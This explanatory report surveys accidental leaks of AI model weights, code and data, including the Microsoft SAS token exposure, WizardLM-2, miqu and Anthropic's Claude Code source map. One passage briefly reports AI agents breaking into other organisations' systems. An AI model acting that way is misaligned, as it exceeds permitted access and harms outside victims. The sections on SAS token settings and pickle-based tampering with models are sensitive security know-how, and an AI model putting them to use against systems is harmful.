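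In the discussion under Mensch's edit, *Might consider attribution*, many users praised his good humour and asked him to release the 16-bit weights as well. One user angrily disagreed, called the model stolen, and pointed out that an early-access version might have serious flaws that Mistral had not yet fixed. Mistral doesn't appear to have released the original weights.

### How much damage did the leak do?

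The commercial damage depends on how close miqu was to what Mistral was selling. According to The Decoder, miqu matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open-weight model, on most measures in early user tests, and beat Mistral Medium on some. In one test, only OpenAI's GPT-4 did better. A user quoted by Second State found that miqu scored just below Mistral Medium on MT-bench, which rates a model's replies in short conversations.

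These were quick tests by enthusiasts, and they didn't all agree. TechBriefly (2024) described a test based on German data protection exams in which miqu answered 17 of 18 multiple-choice questions correctly, while Mixtral answered all 18 correctly and was better at following an instruction to reply only "OK". The result is a reason to doubt that miqu was far ahead of the models Mistral already gave away, though a difference of one question is too small to show that Mixtral was better.

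Mistral may have lost some business to the leaked copy, though no public evidence shows that it did. One user reported running miqu on a rented server that cost $30 a month, and said that nothing else as advanced was available so cheaply. But a company that wanted to build a product on miqu would have had no licence, support or updates from Mistral. Mensch said that Mistral had made good progress since training the model, so paying customers could expect something better.

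The leak probably added little to the danger from AI misuse, because anyone could already download Mixtral, which performed about as well in most tests. It would have been more serious if the leaked model had been much stronger than any public one.

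## How did one link expose 38 terabytes of Microsoft data?

Microsoft's AI researchers posted a signed link to a cloud storage account so that the public could download some image-recognition models. The link opened the whole account, which also contained 38 terabytes of private data. Microsoft's own staff gave the link to everyone who read the download instructions, whereas LLaMA and miqu leaked because a recipient apparently broke the developer's terms. The link stayed public for almost three years, until Wiz found it in June 2023.

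### What the researchers meant to share

The link was in robust-models-transfer, a public GitHub repository of code and models that accompanied the paper *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* In the paper, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) studied image-recognition models trained to resist pictures subtly altered to fool them. They found that these models were a better starting point than ordinary ones for learning new image-recognition tasks, and published the models so that others could replicate the results.

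The models were tiny compared with LLaMA. One of the designs, ResNet-50, has about 26 million weights and takes up roughly 100 megabytes, so 38 terabytes would hold more than 300,000 copies.

Wiz's summary calls the published files "open-source training data", but the body of its account calls them models. "Models" is almost certainly right, because it matches the paper and Microsoft's statement.

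### How a SAS token works

A SAS token is a string of settings at the end of a web address. Microsoft's *Create an account SAS* lists the settings for the account-level type, which the researchers used. The table shows the main settings, with the values Wiz reported for the exposed link.

| Part | Code in the address | What it sets | In the exposed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | ss, srt | Which storage services the token opens, and whether it works on the service as a whole, on containers (top-level folders) or on single files | The entire account |
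| Permissions | sp | What a visitor may do, such as read, write, delete or list files | Full control |
| Expiry | se | When the token stops working | 6 October 2051 |
| Signature | sig | Proof that someone with the account key approved the other settings | Made with the account key |

The creator can also set a start date, and can limit the token to certain internet addresses or to encrypted connections.

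To make the signature, software writes out the account's name and the settings as a single text. It then combines that text with the account key, a secret that gives full access to the account:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(account key, account name + permissions + services + resource types + start + expiry + allowed addresses + protocol + version)

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard calculation that turns a text and a secret key into a 256-bit code.

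The signed text contains the account's name but no file names. A token with wide settings therefore works for every file in the account, even if its owner posts it in the link to a single model. Full control also includes permission to list files, so a visitor could see what else was there.

### The three types of token

Azure has three types of SAS token. Trend Micro, another security company, gives their maximum lifetimes, and *Delete and ReSAStore* (Sivakumaran, 2023) explains how an owner can cancel each one.

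| Type | Signed with | What it can open | Maximum lifetime | How to cancel it early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account SAS | The account key | Anything up to the whole account | 9,999 years | Change the account key |
| Service SAS | The account key | Files or other data in one storage service | 9,999 years | Delete its stored access policy, or change the account key if it has none |
| User delegation SAS | A temporary key tied to a user's login | Containers and files in Azure's main file store | 7 days | Revoke the temporary key, or remove its creator's access |

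A stored access policy is a set of rules that Azure keeps and checks whenever somebody uses the token. The owner can cancel the token by deleting the policy, but only if the creator attached the policy when making the token. Account tokens don't support these policies.

Azure keeps no record of an account token's creation because the employee's browser calculates the signature. Sivakumaran, of the security company WithSecure, published this finding six days before Wiz did and added that administrators can't list existing tokens.

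Because there is no list of account tokens to delete one from, the owner can cancel a token only by changing the key for all of them. Deleting the exposed files may not be enough either. Sivakumaran found that if an owner deleted a container and later made a new one with the same name, the old token opened the new container.

### Three years on GitHub

According to Wiz's timeline, the first token appeared on GitHub on 20 July 2020 and was set to expire on 5 October 2021. On 6 October 2021, someone changed the expiry date to 6 October 2051. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Addresses Misconfigured Token Exposing 38TB of Microsoft Data* (2023) gives 5 October 2021 as the date the token first went online, apparently a confusion with the original expiry date.

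Nobody can extend an existing SAS token, because the signature covers the expiry date. Whoever renewed the link must have made a new token, and could have given it narrower settings. The old link had just expired, so they may have picked a date 30 years away to avoid renewing it again. Neither Microsoft nor Wiz explains the choice.

Wiz found the link on 22 June 2023, while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage, and reported it to Microsoft that day. Microsoft revoked the second token on 24 June, 626 days after it went online and 1,069 days after the first one did. The second token would otherwise have worked for another 28 years.

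Neither company says when the backups entered the account, so the private files may have been exposed for only part of that time. Shir Tamari, Wiz's head of research, said in TechTarget's *Microsoft AI researchers mistakenly expose 38 TB of data* that the overly permissive token had been public for three years. This suggests the first token was also too broad, although Wiz's timeline gives only that token's expiry date.

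Microsoft replaced the link on GitHub on 7 July. The model files appeared the same day on Hugging Face in Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023), a page from the research group of one of the paper's authors. Microsoft finished its internal investigation on 16 August, and both companies published their accounts on 18 September.

### Five separate mistakes

The researchers made the token cover the entire account. If it had covered only a container holding the models, visitors could not have opened the private files.

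The link's token also gave visitors full control, although downloading a model requires only read permission. Even if the token had covered only the models, full control would still have let strangers replace them.

Somebody had stored private backups in the same account as the public models. The account's name began with "robustnessws", which suggests the team used it as general working storage for robustness research. Wiz recommends a dedicated account for anything an organisation shares with outsiders. A dedicated account would have protected the backups despite both mistakes in the token, because a token can't open files in a different account.

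The renewal then prolonged the exposure. Without it, the link would have stopped working after about 15 months.

Finally, Microsoft missed a chance to catch the other mistakes. Microsoft (2023) said it regularly rescans the full history of its public GitHub repositories for exposed secrets, and that this system had detected the link. But the company wrongly classed the finding as a false positive, a harmless item flagged by mistake. It said it had fixed the root cause, but did not say what the cause was, when the scan took place, or whether a person or a program dismissed the finding.

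One possible explanation is that the link looked intentional. Secret scanning usually looks for passwords and keys that nobody meant to publish, but the researchers meant to publish this link. Someone reviewing the alert might have seen a download address for public models and looked no further. Only a reviewer who knew how to read the settings in the address would have seen the problem.

GitHub also runs secret scanning on public code, using a Microsoft-supplied test for SAS tokens. At the time, this test flagged links to sensitive content such as disk images and private keys. A link to an image-recognition model might not have triggered it, even though the same token also gave access to disk backups. After the incident, Microsoft expanded the test to cover any token with excessive permissions or too long a lifetime.

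### What the link exposed

The most sensitive files that Wiz or Microsoft described were backups of two employees' workstations. Wiz found passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees in them. Microsoft said that both employees had since left the company and that the messages were between them and their colleagues.

Neither Wiz nor Microsoft published a full list of the 38 terabytes. Trend Micro later described the contents as employee backups and "AI research artefacts", without giving details. Neither Wiz nor Microsoft reported the loss of secret weights from a frontier model. Wiz had good reason to mention such weights if it found any, because they would have made its discovery far more newsworthy, but it may not have examined every file.

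Microsoft said that the link exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the passwords and keys that Wiz found. It could still be true if the passwords no longer worked, for example because Microsoft had closed the employees' accounts when they left. But someone who found the link in 2021 might have obtained passwords that still worked then, and Microsoft didn't address that possibility.

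It is also unclear whether anyone else opened the private files. A Microsoft spokesperson told TechTarget that the company's investigation "did not identify any other unintended access". But according to Wiz, Azure logs the use of SAS tokens only if the owner turns on logging for that storage account, which costs extra. By default, it keeps only general usage figures, for 93 days. Microsoft didn't say whether its researchers had turned on logging. If they hadn't, the company would have had little evidence about most of the 1,069 days. Even complete logs would have listed any intruders alongside people legitimately downloading models.

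Tamari told TechTarget that practically anyone could have found and exploited the link. An intruder needed no password and little technical skill, because the researchers had published the link in the download instructions.

### How a stranger could have tampered with the models

Permission to overwrite files created a danger for people outside Microsoft. The repository told users to download a model and load it with a script. According to Wiz, the models were in a format based on pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file.

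A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python follows them when it loads the file. Those instructions can make Python call a function, which is useful for rebuilding complicated objects. But an attacker can write an instruction that calls a harmful function, such as one that downloads a virus. The harmful code then runs as soon as the user loads the file, before the model processes any pictures.

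An attacker could therefore have taken one of Microsoft's models, added malicious code, and uploaded it under the original name. The address on GitHub would not have changed, and the model could still have recognised images correctly. Anyone who downloaded and loaded it would have run the malicious code on their computer, which might have had access to a university or company network.

People who downloaded the models before an attack would have had clean copies, so Wiz somewhat overstated the danger when it wrote that "every user who trusts Microsoft's GitHub repository would've been infected by it". Neither Wiz nor Microsoft reported that anyone altered the files, but Microsoft didn't discuss the danger of tampering in its statement or say whether it had checked the models for changes.

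Wiz also seems to have misidentified the models' file format. It attributed the file type, ckpt, to TensorFlow, a software library for building neural networks, but programmers also use that ending, short for "checkpoint", with a rival library called PyTorch. The researchers used model designs from PyTorch, so the files were probably PyTorch files. This correction supports Wiz's warning, because the danger it described comes from pickle, which PyTorch usually uses to save models and TensorFlow's own checkpoint format does not.

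### Was the feature or the user at fault?

Wiz concluded that account SAS tokens are unsafe for sharing files with outsiders and that organisations should avoid using them for this. Microsoft replied that neither Azure Storage nor the SAS feature had a vulnerability, and that people need to create and handle these tokens properly, like any other secret.

The two companies agree about how the tokens work. Microsoft is right that the feature worked as designed, since it gave visitors exactly the access that the researchers had specified. Wiz objects that the design makes serious mistakes easy to commit and hard to notice.

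Both companies had an interest in the argument. Wiz sells tools that find exposed tokens and recommended them in the same article, and Microsoft sells the storage service. Sivakumaran's work is useful because it came out before the disclosure and supports Wiz on the main technical points.

Microsoft's defence was weakest on revocation. It said that an owner can cancel a token at any time by changing the account key, and that SAS also lets owners cancel access to a single container without changing the key. But the second method relies on stored access policies, which account tokens don't support, according to Microsoft's own documentation. The token in this incident was an account token, so Microsoft could revoke it only by changing the key, the disruptive method that Wiz had criticised.

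Microsoft's advice on SAS tokens is close to Wiz's. *Create an account SAS* warns users to protect a token as carefully as the account key. TechRepublic's *White Hat Hackers Discover Microsoft Leak of 38TB of Internal Data* pointed out that eleven days before the disclosure, a Microsoft security article warned that attackers might create powerful, long-lasting tokens to keep their access to an account. Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* now recommends the user delegation type whenever someone needs a SAS token.

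These recommendations would not have suited the researchers very well. Microsoft advises that a SAS link should last an hour or less, and a user delegation token lasts at most a week, but a link in a research repository may need to work for years. The models were also meant for everyone, so their address didn't need to contain a secret. The researchers could have put them in a separate account that anyone could read without a token. The move to Hugging Face had much the same effect, since people can download public models there without a signed link.

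I think Wiz has the stronger practical argument. A company can train its staff to choose the right settings, but among thousands of employees some will still make mistakes, and Azure had no list where Microsoft's administrators could find those mistakes.

### Were there other links like this one?

Trend Micro found four more Microsoft tokens with excessive permissions in 2023. Two of them involved PC Manager, a Microsoft program that cleans up and speeds up Windows computers. Both let anyone read, overwrite, delete and list the files in a storage container that apparently held many versions of the program.

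One of these tokens was in the public list of programs for WinGet, a Microsoft tool that installs software on Windows. According to Trend Micro, an attacker could have altered every version of PC Manager in that container between November 2022 and September 2023. WinGet did have a defence. Its list included a hash of each installer, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and WinGet warned users if the downloaded file didn't match. Users could ignore the warning, however, and Trend Micro thought that some might do so because they trusted the source. Zero Day Initiative's *Microsoft PC Manager SAS Token Incorrect Permission Assignment Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2023) gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. (Zero Day Initiative is Trend Micro's programme for reporting security flaws.)

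The other PC Manager token was behind the download button on the program's official website. Trend Micro considered this more serious, partly because some versions of PC Manager update themselves automatically, so a malicious file might have reached people who already had the program. An attacker would still have lacked Microsoft's signing certificate, so some users or security programs might have become suspicious of the file. Microsoft first replaced the token with a read-only one and later sent users to its app store instead.

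The WinGet token also casts doubt on Microsoft's claim to have fixed its scanner. Microsoft said on 18 September 2023 that the scanner was now detecting and properly reporting all SAS tokens with excessive access. The installer in Trend Micro's example had the same date in its file name, so the token was probably added to Microsoft's public repository on or after that day. Either the scanner missed it or nobody had yet acted on the alert. The scanner may have missed it because the address used PC Manager's own domain rather than a standard Azure one. Trend Micro advises searching for the settings in a SAS token, because the domain can vary.

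Trend Micro reported two more tokens to Microsoft on 3 October. Zero Day Initiative's *Microsoft Azure SQL Managed Instance Documentation SAS Token Incorrect Permission Assignment* (2024) describes one linked to a database service's documentation and again scores it 10. Zero Day Initiative's *Microsoft Azure US Accelarators Synapse SAS Token Incorrect Permission Assignment Authentication Bypass* (2023) describes one linked to a data-analysis service and scores it 8.8. An attacker could have used either token to run code on customers' computers. Neither advisory gives the token's location, so both tokens may have been in places the scanner could not reach.

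Five tokens show that the researchers' mistake was not the only one of its kind at Microsoft. It is unclear how common such mistakes are, because nobody has published how many SAS tokens Microsoft employees create or how many of them are too broad.

In The Record's *Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data from employee workstations*, Wiz co-founder Ami Luttwak blamed the huge amounts of data that AI teams handle and share. That may help explain why the account held so much private data, but the excessive permissions weren't specific to AI work. The other four tokens were in download links for PC Manager, which is ordinary software, and they also gave visitors unnecessary power to overwrite files.

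The software company Wondershare later made a similar mistake with AI models. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Trend Micro had found an overly permissive SAS token in RepairIt, one of Wondershare's AI programs. Trend Micro told Wondershare in April 2025, asked twice for updates, and published the flaw that autumn, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Wondershare Repairit SAS Token Incorrect Permission Assignment Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025). Tampered models would have spread more easily than in Microsoft's case. Microsoft's users had to download and load a model themselves, but RepairIt fetched models from the exposed storage and ran them automatically, as TechRepublic's *Security Breaches Found in AI-Powered Repair Tool Wondershare RepairIt* explained. An attacker who replaced one of those models could have infected users who didn't know that the program had downloaded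 anything.

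## Which other model weights have been released or leaked by mistake?

Good sources support two more cases of model weights reaching the public by mistake: Stability AI's image generator SDXL 0.9 in 2023 and Microsoft's language model WizardLM-2 in 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B also seems to have leaked shortly before its release in 2024, but the evidence is weaker. In each case the developer already planned to publish the model or its next version.

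The table also includes two cases that are often mentioned with accidental weight releases but don't qualify. Only technical details of OpenAI's gpt-oss leaked early, and the NovelAI leak began with a break-in.

| Model | Route | Time until withdrawal or official release | Who noticed | Did copies survive? | Did the developer plan to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL 0.9 (Stability AI, 2023) | Probably someone with early access | Weeks at most | Unknown | Yes | Yes, as version 1.0 |
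| WizardLM-2 (Microsoft, 2024) | The team skipped a required safety test | Hours | Microsoft | Yes | Yes, after the test |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | Unconfirmed, perhaps a Hugging Face page left public | About a day | Users of 4chan and X | Probably | Yes |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | Technical details only | A few days | Unknown | No confirmed leak of weights | Yes |
| NovelAI (Anlatan, 2022) | Break-in | Never published | Unknown | Yes | No |

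### WizardLM-2

In April 2024, WizardLM, a group of researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, announced three language models called WizardLM-2 and posted the weights of two of them on Hugging Face. The larger one was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, which Mistral had published the week before. The team said that in its own tests people liked the model's answers almost as much as those of GPT-4.

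Microsoft removed the weights within hours. The team apologised and said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces insults, threats and other abusive text. It said it had not released a model for months and didn't know the new release process well. It promised to finish the test quickly and publish the model again.

Microsoft required the step that the team missed. Its Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication, and it tested whether a model would do harmful things such as creating violent or disturbing content. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* quotes a report by the technology news site The Information, which learned about the rule from a Microsoft employee. The team mentioned only the toxicity test, so it isn't clear whether the board had looked at WizardLM-2.

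The team's announcement linked to weights in Microsoft's own Hugging Face account, so someone on or working with the team could publish in the company's name. Apparently nothing in the upload process stopped them from doing so without the board's approval.

According to Hugging Face, the withdrawal also included all of the team's earlier open models and datasets, which became private. People had been downloading those models more than 100,000 times a month, and some public demonstrations stopped working without them. In its apology, the team did not explain why models that had been public for months were removed.

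It is not known exactly how long the weights were online. Slashdot dates the release to a Tuesday, while the model's documentation dates it to Monday, 15 April. The time difference between Beijing and the United States may explain the discrepancy.

### Why the withdrawal failed

A few hours was long enough for people to make copies. The larger model has 141 billion parameters, so at two bytes per parameter it takes up 282 GB, which someone could download in about 38 minutes at 1 gigabit a second. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, and credited Memetica with spotting this first. Microsoft declined to comment.

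Microsoft also had less legal power over the copies than Meta had over LLaMA. The team had released both models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable and lets anyone redistribute the material. Microsoft might have argued that the team had no authority to grant that licence, but it doesn't seem to have done so.

One copy, alpindale's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, was still on Hugging Face in July 2026, more than two years after Microsoft withdrew the original. People had downloaded it 9,808 times in the previous month.

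The withdrawal may have made the model more popular. OctoAI, a company that ran AI models for customers, had put WizardLM-2 online shortly before Microsoft removed it, and kept it running afterward. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* described a surge of interest from Reddit users who assumed that the model must be toxic.

### What the missing test might have found

OctoAI had another company, Vijil, test the model for toxicity. Vijil used 9,900 prompts in nine categories, many chosen because they were especially likely to provoke toxic answers. A second AI model judged the replies.

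WizardLM-2 passed 98.33% of the tests on average, compared with 89.46% for the Mixtral model it was built from. The gap was widest for insults, where WizardLM-2 passed 96.5% and Mixtral passed 75.6%. WizardLM-2 did worse only on adversarial attacks, where it passed 96% of the 50 prompts and Mixtral passed them all, a difference of two answers.

OctoAI also reported a score for an older Mistral model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, but the figure, 92.93%, is probably too low and makes WizardLM-2 look clearly better by comparison. The older model's scores in the nine categories average 98.49%, and the overall scores for the other two models equal the averages of their categories. WizardLM-2 was therefore about as well behaved as an ordinary chatbot of the time.

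On this evidence, the team's fine-tuning had made the model less toxic than the one Mistral had already released, so the accidental release added little danger. OctoAI was selling access to WizardLM-2 and had a reason to want a good result, though the test used a standard set of prompts. Vijil measured only offensive language, so a model could pass and still help somebody write malware. Microsoft has not published the results of its own test, and it is unclear whether it finished one.

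Nobody at Microsoft knew the result when the weights went online, so the good score also doesn't excuse the release. The same mistake with a more dangerous model would have been just as hard to reverse.

Microsoft does not appear to have published WizardLM-2 again, though unofficial copies remain. The team's Hugging Face page showed no new release about ten months later, and Wiggers (2025), in *Tencent hires WizardLM team, a Microsoft AI group with an odd history*, reported that the researchers had left for the Chinese company Tencent.

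### Stable Diffusion XL 0.9

SDXL 0.9 was a trial version of an image generator. Stability AI offered the weights to researchers for a limited period to collect feedback before the open release of version 1.0, which it planned for mid-July 2023. Applicants had to log in to Hugging Face with an academic email address and accept a licence that allowed only noncommercial research. Meta had used a similar arrangement for LLaMA a few months earlier, and both models' weights leaked in much the same way.

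Civitai (2023), a website for sharing image models, kept a log of the weeks before the release. It recorded that SDXL 0.9 had "leaked to torrent sites" and that a number of testers and community creators had early access. One of them, or one of the approved researchers, probably shared the files, but no public evidence identifies who. Civitai also had a copy, which it did not share while it waited for permission.

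On 9 July, Stability let everyone download the model, without any official announcement that Civitai could find. Two days later it required applications again, but accepted all of them. Its reasons are unclear. It may have decided that restricting a model already on torrent sites was pointless, and then wanted people to accept the licence before downloading it. The open access could also have been a second mistake, which would explain why it was so quiet and brief.

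Version 1.0 came out on 26 July, so the leak gave the public a slightly worse model a few weeks early. Stability lost some control over the trial, but the leak did not reveal anything the company meant to keep secret.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest model, on 23 July 2024. Shortly before that, somebody posted what seemed to be the model's weights on 4chan.

The accounts of the leak come from a blog and a newsletter, neither with first-hand knowledge. NewBeeNLP, in *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM*, described a Hugging Face page that had appeared and then disappeared, apparently because its owner hadn't made it private in time. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* also traced the files to a Hugging Face page and called the leak accidental. Neither named the page's owner, who could have worked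 for Meta or for a company preparing to offer the model. Both may have been repeating the same rumour.

The file sizes suggest that the leak was real. NewBeeNLP reported 763.84 GB and GenAI360 reported almost 820 GB, but these are probably the same size in different units. Some software counts a gigabyte as 2^30 bytes, or about 1.074 billion, and 763.84 × 1.074 is roughly 820. A model with 405 billion parameters should take up about 810 GB at two bytes per parameter, so the files were the right size for the complete 16-bit model.

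Few people could have done much with the weights before the official release. Holding 820 GB in memory takes at least 11 of the 80 GB data-centre chips that companies commonly used at the time. Downloading the files would also have taken almost two hours on a fast connection. Even if the leak happened exactly as described, it made the weights available only about a day before Meta's planned release.

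### gpt-oss and the search for newer cases

OpenAI released the weights of two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. Its announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), contains some of the evidence for an earlier leak. In a demonstration, a user tells the model that details about it had leaked "in the last couple days" and asks how many experts it has in each layer. (Experts are separate parts of a network, only a few of which work on each token.) The model searches the web and finds an article that gives 36 layers, 128 experts, and 4 experts active at a time.

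Those numbers match the ones OpenAI published, so somebody outside the company had accurate information about the larger model's architecture before the launch. That information isn't enough to run the model, and no first-hand or established source seems to confirm that anyone obtained the weights early.

A leak of the weights at that point would probably have done little harm either. OpenAI had fine-tuned the larger model on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, and concluded that it still didn't reach the level of ability the company classes as high risk. An early copy would have been the same model that everyone could download days later. The WizardLM-2 weights were available for only hours, but their release was potentially worse because the team hadn't done equivalent testing.

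Large open releases create many opportunities for this kind of leak. OpenAI worked with at least 14 hosting and software platforms before the launch so they could support the models from the first day. It didn't say how many received the weights, but a company can't easily prepare to run a model without its weights.

There appears to be no good public evidence of any other accidental exposure of weights from 2025 or 2026. The closest case is Wondershare's storage token, but the company's software already sent the models involved to customers' computers.

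### Why NovelAI is a different kind of case

NovelAI is a paid service that writes stories and generates images. In October 2022 its image models and source code appeared online, and news reports at the time described a break-in. That makes the leak a theft rather than an accidental exposure, although people often list it with the LLaMA leak because both left model weights available for anyone to download.

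Anlatan, the company behind NovelAI, never meant to publish the leaked files, and it pursued copies of them for weeks. *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a page by a Hugging Face user, reproduces the company's 12 November 2022 complaint to Google about an online notebook that distributed "leaked checkpoint" files from NovelAI. Anlatan also told GitHub that one user had linked to its model and development code for the second time.

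Both complaints treat the material as pirated software, and their wording would be much the same if an employee had uploaded it by accident. A takedown notice is therefore good evidence that weights got out but poor evidence of how it happened, and the word "leaked" doesn't establish whether the release was accidental.

### Have the weights of a closed frontier model leaked?

None of these cases involved the weights of a closed frontier model, meaning one that was among the most capable of its time and the developer intended to keep on its own servers. Llama 3.1 405B was probably the most capable model on the list and beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on some tests, but Meta was about to release it publicly. NovelAI's models were closed, but they were specialised image generators.

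LLaMA and miqu don't change the answer. LLaMA was never fully closed. Miqu comes closest to changing it, but customers already had copies of the model and GPT-4 was stronger.

This pattern may arise because a developer can keep a closed model on far fewer computers than an open or gated one, which leaves fewer opportunities for a mistake. It could also arise because mistakes with closed models are much less likely to become public.

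### Ro Khanna's letters

On 30 September 2026, Congressman Ro Khanna wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) to request information that might help to settle this. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights, and asked how they defend against such theft. Khanna represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China.

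Reuters obtained the letters. In *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, its reporter Alper quoted Khanna's warning that a theft by a hostile group could endanger all of humanity and a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI. She also noted that few cases of stolen weights are known, but there are many reports of distillation. The five companies did not immediately respond to her, and none appears to have published a reply to Khanna since.

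Senators had questioned AI companies before Khanna did. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reported that they sent identical letters to nine companies in April, with nine questions to answer by 20 May. They asked how the companies vet and monitor staff with special access, and how many Chinese nationals could reach the weights or closely related material. According to the Office of Senator Banks (2026), they also asked whether each company had a policy of notifying the government when it detected a security threat. The companies' answers don't appear to be public either.

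Even complete replies to Khanna could omit accidental exposures, because he asked about attempts by hostile actors. If an engineer had left a storage account open for a month, the company could answer truthfully without mentioning it, as long as it had found no sign that an intruder used the account.

### Why a clean public record is weak evidence

A lack of known exposures is reassuring only if exposures usually become public. Suppose, for illustration, that three closed frontier models had been exposed, and that each exposure independently had a 20% chance of becoming public. The chance that outsiders would have heard of none of them is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. If each exposure had a 90% chance of becoming public, the figure would be 0.1%.

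Whether a leak becomes publicly known depends on what happens to the files. The people who leaked LLaMA and miqu put them where anyone could find them, and users discussed both within days. If somebody had similarly posted the weights of a leading closed model, the public would almost certainly know. The absence of any such leak from the record is therefore fairly good evidence that no such model is circulating openly.

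It is much weaker evidence about copies that stayed private. A spy or competitor would have good reason to keep quiet about a stolen model. An employee who finds an open storage account may simply close it, and the company may not be able to tell from its logs whether anyone else had already accessed it.

Companies also don't always announce the incidents they find. The AI music company Suno discovered in November 2025 that someone had obtained some of its source code, but the public learned of it only in 2026, after the hacker came forward. Suno described the incident as limited and the code as mostly outdated, according to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*. The hacker claimed to have accessed the details of hundreds of thousands of customers, which Suno disputed. Nialler9, a music website, reported that Suno had not notified its users. This incident involved stolen code rather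 than exposed weights, but a company that had lost weights would have at least as much reason to avoid publicity.

Regulators have not filled the gap so far. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each reported that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The Next Web pointed out that the companies had disclosed all of these incidents themselves and that no regulator had caught any of them. The disclosures show that AI companies sometimes publish embarrassing news, but several of the incidents had outside victims who might have spoken up anyway. If a company misplaces a copy of its own weights, it may be the only one that knows.

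Governments may also know more than they publish. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report on Chinese AI models. One of its five main findings was that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, but none of them mentions stolen weights. The report also has a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee found no theft of weights or left it out of the public version.

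## How often do AI companies expose data, code and credentials by mistake?

AI companies have repeatedly exposed private files and source code by mistake, but the known cases are too few, and were found too haphazardly, to estimate how often this happens. Within a week in March 2026, Anthropic left thousands of unpublished files open to the public and then accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, one of its most popular products. Neither incident is reported to have exposed model weights.

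### Anthropic's unpublished files

Anthropic used a content management system from an outside supplier to store the text, images and documents for its web pages. The system made every uploaded file public unless the user marked it as private, according to Beatrice Nolan, the Fortune reporter who first reported the exposure (*Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, 2026).

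That default suits a website, since most of its files are meant for the public. But an employee who forgot to change the setting would make a draft public without noticing, because the draft wouldn't appear on any page of the site. A stranger could still find it, because the system answered requests from anyone, without a login, and returned information about unpublished files as well as published ones. In the Microsoft case, a researcher chose settings that were too broad, whereas here the settings were broad by default and somebody had to remember to narrow them.

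Fortune asked Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, to review the material. He found nearly 3,000 files that Anthropic had not published on its news or research pages. Fortune alerted Anthropic on 26 March, and the company closed off the files that day. Neither Fortune nor Anthropic said how long the files had been open or how many other people had looked at them.

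Many of the files were unused banners, logos and other images, so the lapse was less serious than one might assume from the number of files. A few were more sensitive, including an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave and a PDF describing a private retreat for the heads of large European companies.

The most newsworthy file was a draft announcement of a new model, Claude Mythos. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that the draft called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The draft also proposed giving the model first to organisations that defend computer systems, so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) described two versions of the draft, the second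 of which renamed the model Capybara in the title and main text but still called it Claude Mythos in the subtitle.

Competitors therefore learned about Anthropic's plans early, and Anthropic had to confirm that it was testing Mythos with selected customers. The exposure did not help anyone run or copy the model.

Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said that its AI tools played no part. It described the files as early drafts that did not involve its AI systems, customer data, core infrastructure or security architecture. This description fits what Fortune reported about the draft announcement, but "early drafts" is an odd term for the retreat document and the parental leave image.

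### How a debugging file exposed Claude Code

Claude Code is a programming assistant that users install on their own computers. It sends their requests to a Claude model, which stays on a server. Anthropic distributes the program through npm, a public registry of JavaScript code packages.

Anthropic's engineers write Claude Code in TypeScript, a language related to JavaScript, with meaningful names and explanatory comments. Before a release, a tool called a bundler combines their files into compact JavaScript. It removes the comments and shortens the names, so "calculateTotalCost" might become "a". The result runs normally but is hard for people to read.

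This also makes the program hard for its own engineers to debug. If it crashes, the error points to a line of compact code instead of the line an engineer wrote. A source map solves this by recording which part of the original code each piece of compact code came from. It can also contain the original code.

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with a source map inside. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* traces this to two settings. Bun, the bundler Anthropic used, produces source maps by default, and the project's list of files to leave out of the npm package didn't cover them. Anyone who installed the update received a 59.8-megabyte file that led to about 512,000 lines of original code in 1,900 files.

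Accounts differ on where that code was. Trend Micro said it was in the source map itself, but Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) and InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* reported that the map pointed to a zip archive in Anthropic's cloud storage. Both could be right. The map was large enough to hold the code, with about 117 bytes per line (59.8 million bytes divided by 512,000 lines), more than a typical line needs. If the archive was also open, Anthropic had made a second mistake, and withdrawing the package would not have closed the archive.

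Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, spotted the file and announced it on X the same day. The Hacker News reported a few days later that the post had more than 28.8 million views. Anthropic withdrew the version from npm.

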